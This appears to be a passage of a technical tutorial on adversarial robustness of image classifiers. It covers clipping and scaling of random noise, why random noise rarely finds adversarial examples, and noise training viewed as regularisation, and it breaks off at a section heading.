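Widening the interval also makes uniform noise longer. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) combines noise with an FGSM step in training, and by default draws the noise uniformly between −2ε and 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the noise alone is typically 2.01 long, which is longer than any perturbation within the neighbourhood.

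### Two clipping operations

Clipping to the neighbourhood limits the change to a pixel, and clipping to the pixel range limits the pixel's final value. Suppose that ε is 0.03 and the noise is Gaussian, so some noise values fall outside the bound. The table shows the effect of both operations on four pixels.

| Pixel | Clean value | Noise drawn | After clipping to the neighbourhood | Clean value plus noise | After clipping to the pixel range | Final change |
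|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| White | 1.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Mid-grey | 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.53 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| Dark grey | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The black pixel needs only the pixel-range clip, because its noise is within the bound but would make it darker than black. The white and mid-grey pixels need only the neighbourhood clip, and the dark grey pixel needs both.

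Without the neighbourhood clip, the white pixel would end at 0.95, putting the noisy image outside the neighbourhood. Without the pixel-range clip, the black pixel would end at −0.02. No image file can hold that value, but a network processes it without an error because its first layer multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives.

Clipping to the pixel range cannot push an image out of the neighbourhood. Each clean pixel value is between 0 and 1, so moving an invalid value to the nearest valid one brings it closer to the clean value. For the same reason, applying the two clips to $x + \delta$ in either order gives the same result.

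Uniform noise between −ε and ε and random-sign noise never exceed the bound, so they don't need to be clipped to the neighbourhood. The wider noise of de Jorge and colleagues exceeds the bound in half of the pixels on average. Clipping would set the noise in those pixels to the bound and reduce its overall length from 2.01 to 1.42. Their published algorithm deliberately omits this clip because it would also reduce the FGSM step.

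Software libraries handle the two clips differently. CleverHans, a library of attacks, includes a random-noise attack that supports only the L-infinity norm and has settings for epsilon and the lowest and highest valid pixel values. Captum, a library for analysing PyTorch models, sets the pixel limits in its attack code to minus and plus infinity by default, so pixels can leave the valid range unless the user sets other limits.

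The timing of the clip can matter when a gradient step follows the noise. One attack in Hyperion, a machine-learning toolkit, first adds random-sign noise of size α and then takes a gradient step of size ε − α. The two sizes add up to ε, so the attack needs no neighbourhood clip. But it clips to the pixel range only at the end, so it computes the gradient on an image in which about half of the black pixels are negative.

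### How pixel-range clipping shifts the brightness

Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a mean of zero, but clipping to the pixel range changes this for pixels close to black or white. A black pixel receives negative noise half of the time, and the clip cancels it. Otherwise its noise lies evenly between 0 and ε, with a mean of ε/2. The average change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \tfrac{\epsilon}{4}.$$

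A white pixel likewise darkens by ε/4 on average. A pixel with a clean value $t$ between 0 and ε brightens by an average of $(\epsilon - t)^2 / 4\epsilon$, which is ε/16 at $t$ = ε/2. The average change is zero for pixels at least ε from both black and white.

The shift is larger for noise that tends to be closer to the bound. On average, random-sign noise brightens a black pixel by ε/2, and Gaussian noise with σ = ε, clipped to the neighbourhood, brightens it by 0.32ε.

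Clipping has a small effect on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, clipping uniform noise shifts a pixel's average value by at most two brightness levels, and only if the pixel is within eight levels of black or white.

MNIST is different because most of its pixels are black background and epsilon is about ten times as large. At ε = 0.3, clipped uniform noise raises the background to an average of 0.075 and lowers white strokes to an average of 0.925, so the contrast between them falls from 1 to 0.85. In a digit with 600 black pixels, this adds as much total brightness to the background as turning 45 of those pixels white. A network trained only on noisy copies therefore learns from images that are systematically greyer than the clean test images.

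Clipping also makes the noise smaller than its nominal size. If all 784 pixels are pure black or white, about half of them keep their original values after clipping, and the typical L2 length of the noise falls from 4.85 to 3.43.

Pixel-range clipping also makes the average effect of the noise on the linearised loss nonzero in general. The clipped noise lightens the black background on average, so each black pixel adds ε/4 times its gradient entry to the average change in loss.

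A black pixel can only become lighter, so any valid noise on it has a positive mean, whatever the distribution, unless the noise is always zero. A program could narrow the interval for each pixel until it fits symmetrically inside the valid range, but black and white pixels would then receive no noise. Omitting the clip to the valid pixel range keeps the mean at zero but trains the network on values that no real image contains.

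### Clipping and redrawing

A program can redraw a value that falls outside its limits until it gets one inside them, instead of clipping it. This spreads the outlying values over the permitted interval in proportion to the original distribution, whereas clipping moves each one to the nearest limit.

For Gaussian noise with σ = ε, clipping leaves 32% of the values on the bound. Redrawing the values that fall outside the bound avoids this and reduces the typical length of the noise at 8/255 from 1.25 to 0.94, slightly less than that of uniform noise. Two programs that both use "Gaussian noise limited to epsilon" can therefore produce noise whose length differs by a third.

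Kurakin and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution, which is the distribution that redrawing produces. They set the standard deviation to ε/2, so the bound is two standard deviations from zero. On a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, such noise would have a typical length of 0.76. Clipping the same Gaussian would give 0.83. The difference is small because only 4.6% of the Gaussian's values fall outside the bound.

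A program has to redraw individual pixel values rather than whole images, because with σ = ε the chance that all 3,072 values fall within the bound is $0.683^{3072}$, or about one in $10^{509}$. Since the values are independent, redrawing only those outside the bound gives the same distribution as redrawing whole images until one fits.

Redrawing can also replace the pixel-range clip, but it increases the shift in brightness. A black pixel's redrawn value is spread evenly between 0 and ε, so the pixel brightens by ε/2 on average, compared with ε/4 under clipping. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this raises the background to an average of 0.15. Redrawing makes every valid image in the neighbourhood equally likely. Clipping does not, because it leaves about half of the pixels in a black background at exactly zero.

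### Noise on normalised pixels

The most common way to get the size of the noise wrong is to add it after normalisation. Many programs do not feed pixel values between 0 and 1 into the network directly. They first subtract the mean of each colour channel over the dataset and divide by a standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

One set of normalisation constants used for CIFAR-10 has means of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.202, 0.199 and 0.201. Suppose a program adds uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 to the normalised image $z$. The largest possible change, 8/255 = 0.0314, changes a red pixel by 0.0314 × 0.202 = 0.0063, or 1.6 brightness levels instead of the intended eight. The noise is about a fifth of its intended size, and its typical length is 0.20 instead of 1.00.

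The same mistake in an attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, because the attack searches only a small part of the stated neighbourhood.

Pixel-range clipping does more obvious damage if it comes after normalisation. A red value between 0 and 1 normalises to between about −2.43 and 2.52. Clipping the normalised value to the range from 0 to 1 turns every original red value below 0.491 into 0.491 and every one above 0.693 into 0.693, which removes most of the contrast in the image.

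The safest remedy is to add and clip the noise while the pixels are still scaled between 0 and 1, and to normalise afterwards. Making normalisation the first layer of the network enforces this order. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, requires input images with values between 0 and 1 and uses a default epsilon of 8/255 for FGSM.

If the images are already normalised, the program can divide epsilon by each channel's standard deviation $s$, which gives 0.155 for red, 0.158 for green and 0.156 for blue. Subtracting the channel's mean $m$ does not affect the size of the noise. The limits of the pixel range become $(0-m)/s$ and $(1-m)/s$. However, if the rescaled epsilon is passed to code that expects pixels between 0 and 1, the noise reaches about 40 brightness levels, five times as many as intended.

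Confusing the 0 to 255 scale with the 0 to 1 scale causes a still larger error. The code repository for *N-FGSM* (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) gives an example command with an epsilon of 8, in brightness levels, and a noise setting of 2, which is a multiple of epsilon and matches the paper's default. Using that 8 in a program that works on the 0 to 1 scale would replace the image almost entirely with noise. In a tutorial on attacking an MNIST classifier, PyTorch warns that epsilon should not exceed 1 when the data range from 0 to 1. That limit rules out an epsilon of 8, but not an epsilon of 8/255 applied to normalised pixels. MindSpore's MindArmour source code defines epsilon as a proportion of the data range, so the same setting works on either scale if the user states the range correctly.

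To catch all of these errors, the programmer can convert a noisy image back to the 0 to 1 scale, subtract the clean image and measure the difference. For uniform noise on a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the largest absolute change should be just below 0.0314, and the L2 length of the difference should be close to 1.00, or somewhat less if the image has many pixels near black or white.

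## Why random noise almost never finds an adversarial example

Thousands of noisy copies of an image may include no adversarial examples, even when an attacker can find one in a single step. A linear score explains most of this difference, because the worst perturbation and the typical effect of noise both have exact formulas.

### Noise and the worst perturbation on a linear score

Suppose a two-class classifier chooses the class by the sign of the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ has one weight for each pixel. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. The worst perturbation, as with FGSM, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm of the weights.

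Uniform noise on a single pixel has a mean of zero and a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$. Because the noise values are independent, the variances of their contributions to the score add up to $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/3$, so the change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{3}$.

If all $d$ weights have the same size $c$, then $\|w\|_1 = cd$ and $\|w\|_2 = c\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio of the worst change to the standard deviation of the noise is

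$$\frac{\epsilon\, c\, d}{\epsilon\, c \sqrt{d}/\sqrt{3}} = \sqrt{3d} = \sqrt{9216} = 96.$$

The worst-case change in the linear model's output is 96 standard deviations from the mean change under random noise. The worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number, because the contributions from different pixels mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough pixels, and that training with mean-zero noise is a very inefficient way to prevent them.

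An attacker rarely needs to change the pixels by the full amount allowed, usually 8/255. Suppose that changing each pixel by 0.8/255, a tenth of that bound, is enough to flip the answer. Uniform noise at the full 8/255 would still have to move the score by 9.6 standard deviations in the right direction, which happens less than once in $10^{21}$ draws. The noise has even a 1% chance of flipping the answer only if an attacker could do it by changing each pixel by 0.19/255 or less, about a fifth of one brightness level.

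Random-sign noise is as long as an FGSM perturbation, which is long enough to do great harm, but it almost never points in a harmful direction. Its standard deviation on the score is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, so the worst case is 55 standard deviations away instead of 96. To move the score by a tenth of the maximum, the noise must have the right sign on 55% of the pixels, or 1,690 of 3,072, compared with 1,536 on average. The probability of this is roughly one in 70 million.

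The gap between random and worst-case noise is smaller when the weights are unequal. In the extreme case where a classifier uses only one pixel, the worst change is 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and one uniform draw in twenty achieves at least 90% of it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved the general rule for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. To change the answer with some fixed small probability, uniform noise has to be wider than the smallest epsilon at which an attacker can change it, by a factor of the order of $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$.

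That factor is 1 for the one-pixel classifier and $\sqrt{d}$ for equal-sized weights. If the direction of the weights is random, it approaches $0.80\sqrt{d}$, or about 44 for CIFAR-10, so the worst case is still 77 standard deviations from the mean. The analysis also applies to storing an image with fewer brightness levels, since the rounding errors resemble uniform noise. Classifiers should therefore tolerate such rounding well, as earlier experiments found.

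### Random directions and curved boundaries

A neural network's score is not linear, so the comparison between random noise and adversarial perturbations starts from the network's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Let $r$ be the L2 distance from a clean image to the nearest point of the boundary. An attacker who knows the boundary can reach it with a perturbation of length $r$, perpendicular to the surface.

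A step in a random direction moves an image only a little along the shortest path to the decision boundary. The squares of the $d$ components of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical component has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random step of length $t$ therefore moves the image only about $t/\sqrt{d}$ toward or away from a flat boundary. To cross a boundary at distance $r$, $t$ has to be about $r\sqrt{d}$.

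Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the required length is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times $r$ with high probability. They allowed movement both ways along the random line, so a direction could not fail merely by pointing away from the boundary. For a flat boundary and CIFAR-10 images ($d$ = 3,072), half of all random lines cross the boundary only beyond $82r$, and one in twenty crosses within $28r$. For an ImageNet photograph, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, seven times as large as for CIFAR-10.

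They also studied a mixture of noise and attack, in which the attacker looks for the shortest harmful perturbation that combines $m$ random directions. The required length falls to about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. With $m$ at 1% of $d$, or 31 directions for CIFAR-10, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as the best attack. Letting the attacker combine a small number of random directions therefore removes much of the protection that randomness gives. In one demonstration, the attacker could combine only shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a combination too faint to see still made the network misclassify the image.

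For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point of it, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and used the smaller of the balls on the two sides. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, and it is zero for a flat one. For a single random direction, the condition is

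$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta\, d},$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and increases with the probability that the theorem has to guarantee. Even at $\zeta$ = 1, the smallest radius must be at least 15,360 times the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10. Guaranteeing the two-class result with a probability of 80% raises $\zeta$ to about 1,090 and the ratio to about 17 million.

This condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure $\kappa$ directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary. In these slices, the boundary was nearly straight except at junctions, where the boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. The condition does not apply to junctions. The curvature in the slices satisfied the condition for about $d/1000$ random directions, but they do not claim that it did for a single random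 direction.

The numerical tests have a similar limit. They compared the predicted length $r\sqrt{d/m}$ with measurements on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The average ratio of measured to predicted length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 down to $m = d/100$, the smallest number of directions in the table, so the prediction for a single random direction extrapolates from these results.

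Franceschi and colleagues later replaced the curvature condition with a weaker one. Near the point closest to the image, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes, and it can have the corners and folds that many neural networks produce. The factor from the linear case then still applies, with the gradient at the closest boundary point in place of the weights. Their experiments on image classifiers also matched these predictions.

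### The probability that a draw crosses the boundary

Sutton and colleagues turned the geometry into a probability. They considered noise drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius $R$ around the image, with a flat boundary at a distance $r$ smaller than $R$. The probability that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

A comparison of volumes proves it. Every point of the ball that lies beyond the boundary is within $\sqrt{R^2 - r^2}$ of the boundary point closest to the image, so all these points fit into half of a smaller ball with that radius. A ball's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so this half-ball fills at most the stated share of the original ball.

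The power $d/2$ makes the probability tiny. For $d$ = 3,072 and a noise radius five times the distance to the boundary, the term in brackets is 0.96, and the bound is half of $0.96^{1536}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. The table gives the bound and the approximate true probability for a flat boundary at several radii, using the same $d$.

| Noise radius divided by distance to the boundary | Upper bound | Probability for a flat boundary |
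|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 27% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 29% |

Random noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation almost never succeeds, while noise thirty times as long succeeds in about one draw in thirty. The success rate rises this sharply because the component of the noise perpendicular to the decision boundary is approximately normal, with standard deviation $R/\sqrt{d}$, where $R$ is the length of the noise and $d$ is the input dimension. The boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away for the shorter noise and 1.8 for the longer.

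Sutton and colleagues point out that the noise need not come from a ball, since uniform noise on a cube also has a nearly constant length. But they warn that this length grows with $\sqrt{d}$ when the bound per pixel stays fixed. The probability of crossing a boundary at a given L2 distance then no longer falls as images get larger. With a bound of 8/255 per pixel, the component of uniform noise along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.018, regardless of the number of pixels. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations away for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

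Under a per-pixel bound, an attacker can move farther from the clean image when the image is larger. The corners of the neighbourhood are at a distance of 1.74 from the clean image on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Even on larger images, random noise moves the image only a short distance in any one direction.

### A sampling test on trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave in this way, Sutton and colleagues trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked every correctly classified image only in the direction of the loss gradient, trying 256 lengths between 0 and 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the network's answer. For each image where the attack succeeded, they tested 2,000 random perturbations from an L2 ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack. They did not clip the perturbed images to the pixel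 range.

They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on photographs of German traffic signs. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, with perturbations ten times as long as the attack. The table gives results on test images. An image counts as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the network's answer.

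| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Flipped at 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Flipped at 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | – | – |
| Flipped at 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The first three columns are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes, so the CIFAR-10 figures cover nine of the 45 networks. The choice of pairs matters at the largest radius, ten times the attack's length, where the median across all 45 networks is 29% and individual results range from 5% to 59%. Noise of the same length as the attack flipped at most 0.26% of the test images for any pair.

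The CIFAR-10 figure of 40.57% at ten times the attack's length is far higher than we would expect from the theorem. If the attack's length were the true distance to a flat boundary, each draw would succeed with probability at most $10^{-7}$, and 2,000 draws would flip at most 0.02% of the images.

However, the attack's length is the distance to the boundary in only one direction, which the attacker calculated at the clean image. The boundary may be closer in another direction, and a modest difference is enough to explain the result. If a flat boundary lay at 61% of the attack's length, a random draw ten times as long as the attack would succeed with a probability of 0.035%, and at least one of 2,000 draws would succeed about half of the time.

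Two images that Sutton and colleagues show in detail fit this explanation. For a picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations at ten times that length changed the answer. A flat boundary would produce that rate if it were 0.61 from the image, less than a third of the attack's length. For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and only four of the 2,000 random perturbations at ten times that length changed the answer, the rate expected from a flat boundary at a distance of 0.20.

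Real boundaries also curve, and noise this large goes well beyond the region where a flat approximation is reliable. The noise on the cat typically changed a pixel by 0.35, and in one example the largest change was 1.83, more than the range from black to white. At such distances the boundary may bend towards the image in many directions that a local attack does not search. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this curvature from the effect of overestimating the distance.

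The ImageNet results agree with the predicted effect of dimension. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation flipped only 1.4% to 2.5% of the attackable images. The networks and tasks also differ, so the gap between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results can't be attributed to dimension alone.

### Why a margin hides the danger

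Sutton and colleagues constructed a simple classifier that is accurate, easy to attack and stable under noise. Each class is a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary lies midway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.2 apart, the balls overlap almost completely in three dimensions, and the classifier does little better than guessing. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so a typical point is about 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side.

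Sutton and colleagues proved that, when the data is spread evenly over the balls, the classifier mislabels at most one point in ten million. A perturbation of length 0.2 in the right direction causes an error at all but one point in ten million. Yet a perturbation drawn at random from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error with probability at most about 0.002%. They also proved more general versions, which allow other data distributions and boundaries that bend to a limited degree.

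The example depends on the margin, the gap between typical points and the boundary. Replacing the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch, and putting the boundary along the shared face, removes this gap. The classifier is still perfectly accurate, but most points now lie extremely close to the boundary, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio between the two stays about constant.

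Sutton and colleagues proved that the probability of changing the answer then stays above a positive constant however large $d$ becomes. As $d$ grows, the probability approaches $\arctan(R)/\pi$ for noise of radius $R$, which is 3.2% at a radius of 0.1 and 25% at a radius of 1. A tester would notice the problem within a few dozen draws.

A margin makes a classifier more robust because an attacker has to change an image more to get it misclassified. But in high dimensions, a margin much shorter than the noise is enough to make the noise harmless. Training that moves the boundary a short distance away from the images can therefore remove nearly all errors under noise while leaving most images vulnerable to attack. When Sutton and colleagues added noise during training, they found that most images remained vulnerable.

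### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

The same geometry also allows the reverse inference, from a classifier's making some errors on noisy copies of an image to how close an adversarial example must be. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) studies this inference for unbounded Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel.

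Suppose the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary at distance $r$. The noise component perpendicular to the boundary is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a noisy copy crosses with probability $p = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

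If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma$ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is $0.1\sqrt{3072}$ = 5.54 away, so the nearest adversarial example is 24 times closer than a typical copy. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

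The distance also changes slowly as the error rate falls. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Error rate on noisy copies | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion moves the boundary from 0.23 to only 0.60 away from the clean image. Even with one error in a billion, the classifier has an adversarial example about nine times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

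Ford and colleagues then tested how well the formula describes neural networks. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error, which gives an upper limit on its distance. Most results were close to the half-space prediction for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

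When noise with $\sigma$ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that error rate, the formula puts the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which PGD found one. But when the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an image that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class therefore can't be used to estimate how close the others are.

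Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through such images. In these slices, the error from random noise and the error from PGD usually belonged to the same large region with a nearly straight edge, rather than being isolated flaws scattered around the image, as adversarial examples are often pictured. Noise misses this region, despite its size, because it almost always moves the image nearly parallel to the edge.

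### A bound without a flat boundary

One result of Ford and colleagues holds for any classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality (1975) implies that, among all error sets with the same error rate under Gaussian noise, a half-space gives the largest median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If the error rate is $p$, below one half, the median distance is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With 1% errors at $\sigma$ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

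The inequality applies to noisy copies, and the clean image may be much farther from an error. For example, a classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Gaussian noise at $\sigma$ = 0.1 has a length close to 5.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so this classifier is also wrong on 1% of noisy copies. The median copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Inferring that the clean image has a nearby adversarial example therefore requires the boundary to be roughly flat.

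Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances from the noisy copies to the nearest errors PGD found were already close to the maximum that the error rates allowed, so these networks could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, mainly because it reduced those errors.

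Other researchers have tried to extend the argument to clean images using a property called concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* summarises this work.

The data distribution has this property if most of it lies close to even a small set of errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that most correctly classified images then lie near an error, and that the perturbation needed to reach one shrinks as the dimension grows. Such proofs need a precise description of the data, and Ford and colleagues note that the proofs typically deal with simple artificial distributions instead of photographs.

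### What a test with random noise can reveal

Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is a poor way to detect adversarial examples, while Ford and colleagues infer that adversarial examples exist from errors on noisy images. These conclusions are compatible because they concern noise of different lengths. Sutton and colleagues mostly consider noise up to ten times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation. At ten times that length, noise crosses a flat boundary about once in 70 million draws on CIFAR-10. In the example with 1% errors, which the same formula covers, the noise is 24 times as long as the shortest harmful perturbation.

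A random-noise test that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that there are no adversarial examples nearby. If a model classifies 2,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, its true error rate under that noise is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, so a flat decision boundary must be at least 3.0 standard deviations of the noise away. For uniform noise at 8/255 and equal-sized weights, this only rules out adversarial examples that change each pixel by less than 0.25/255. A million draws without an error would raise that limit only to 0.38/255, less than a twentieth of epsilon.

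A measurable error rate under large noise is much more informative. If noise with $\sigma$ = 0.1 causes 1% errors and the boundary is flat, the boundary is 0.23 away. An attacker who can spread that distance evenly over the pixels needs to change each by only about 1/255, well inside the usual neighbourhood. Noise with $\sigma$ = 0.1 typically changes a pixel by 25 brightness levels, three times the bound.

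Ford and colleagues proposed accuracy under Gaussian noise as a check on new defences. The check needs only the classifier's predictions, so useless gradients cannot inflate the result as they can with PGD. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, a reduced number of brightness levels, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Running this test would have given the designers an early warning that the apparent robustness came from useless gradients.

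Testing a network's accuracy under random noise can wrongly suggest that it isn't robust to attacks. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Good accuracy under noise doesn't establish robustness to attacks either. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on Gaussian noise increased the noise level the network could tolerate more than adversarial training did, but it increased the distance to the nearest adversarial examples less.

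## Training on random noise alone

Random noise within epsilon almost never produces an adversarial example, so training on noise rarely includes the images that matter most for robustness. It can still help indirectly, because keeping the average loss low over the neighbourhood may require the network to be less sensitive to its input, which makes it harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how much the weakness that an attacker exploits raises the average loss.

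### What noise training minimises

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the clean image $x$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives whose entry $H_{ij}$ gives the rate at which $g_i$ changes as pixel $j$ increases. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j .$$

Noise training averages this expression over many draws. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a mean of zero, so the gradient term disappears. The noise values of different pixels are independent, so the products $\delta_i\delta_j$ also average to zero unless $i = j$, and $\delta_i^2$ averages to ε²/3. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and its sum is the trace:

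$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

An attacker gives every $\delta_i$ the sign of $g_i$, so the gradient term survives in full:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

Bishop derived the noise penalty in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that favours smooth functions. For a network with one output $f$ and a squared-error loss, training with noise amounts to penalising the squared length of the output's gradient. With uniform noise, the penalty is $\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2$, so noise training discourages sensitivity to the pixels, but only weakly.

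The penalty from random noise is weak partly because it scales with ε², while the worst-case penalty scales with ε. At ε = 8/255, the factor for uniform noise, ε²/6, is 0.00016, compared with 0.031 for the worst case. Other noise distributions change the factor only modestly. Random-sign noise gives ε²/2, three times as much as uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives σ²/2.

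A large number of pixels weakens the penalty further. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along $d$ perpendicular directions, and the trace is their sum. Noise of length $\|\delta\|_2$ therefore adds to the loss half its squared length times the average curvature. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) applied the same expansion to a network's confidence in a class and bounded the effect of any perturbation by the largest curvature instead of the average. If the function curves along only one of the 3,072 perpendicular directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the average curvature is 1/3,072 of the largest.

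Logistic regression shows the combined effect. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of the correct class, and the two penalised losses are

$$\text{noise:}\ \ \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{6}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2, \qquad \text{worst case:}\ \ \log\!\big(1+e^{-m+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The noise formula is an approximation, while the worst-case formula is exact.

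Suppose such a model has 3,072 weights of equal size and gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.9, for a clean loss of 0.105, and that the strongest attack lowers the score by 4. The attack reduces the probability to 0.14 and raises the loss to 1.96. Uniform noise of the same epsilon moves the score by only 0.042 in a typical draw and raises the average loss by 0.00008. Removing the weakness would reduce the adversarial training loss by 1.85, but would reduce the noise training loss by less than one part in a thousand. Training on noise therefore gives the optimiser almost no signal to remove it.

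Both penalties shrink as the model's predictions become more confident. At a clean probability of 0.99, the noise penalty is about 0.000009 and the attack penalty is 0.43. Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted these penalties with an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. They trained maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at an epsilon of 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

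The expansion holds only for small noise. Many image networks are piecewise linear, so their scores change at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off. The Hessian does not capture the joins between the linear pieces, and large noise crosses many of them. Noise much larger than epsilon can therefore affect a network more than the formula predicts, and the more successful noise experiments all use large noise.

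### Noise controls on MNIST

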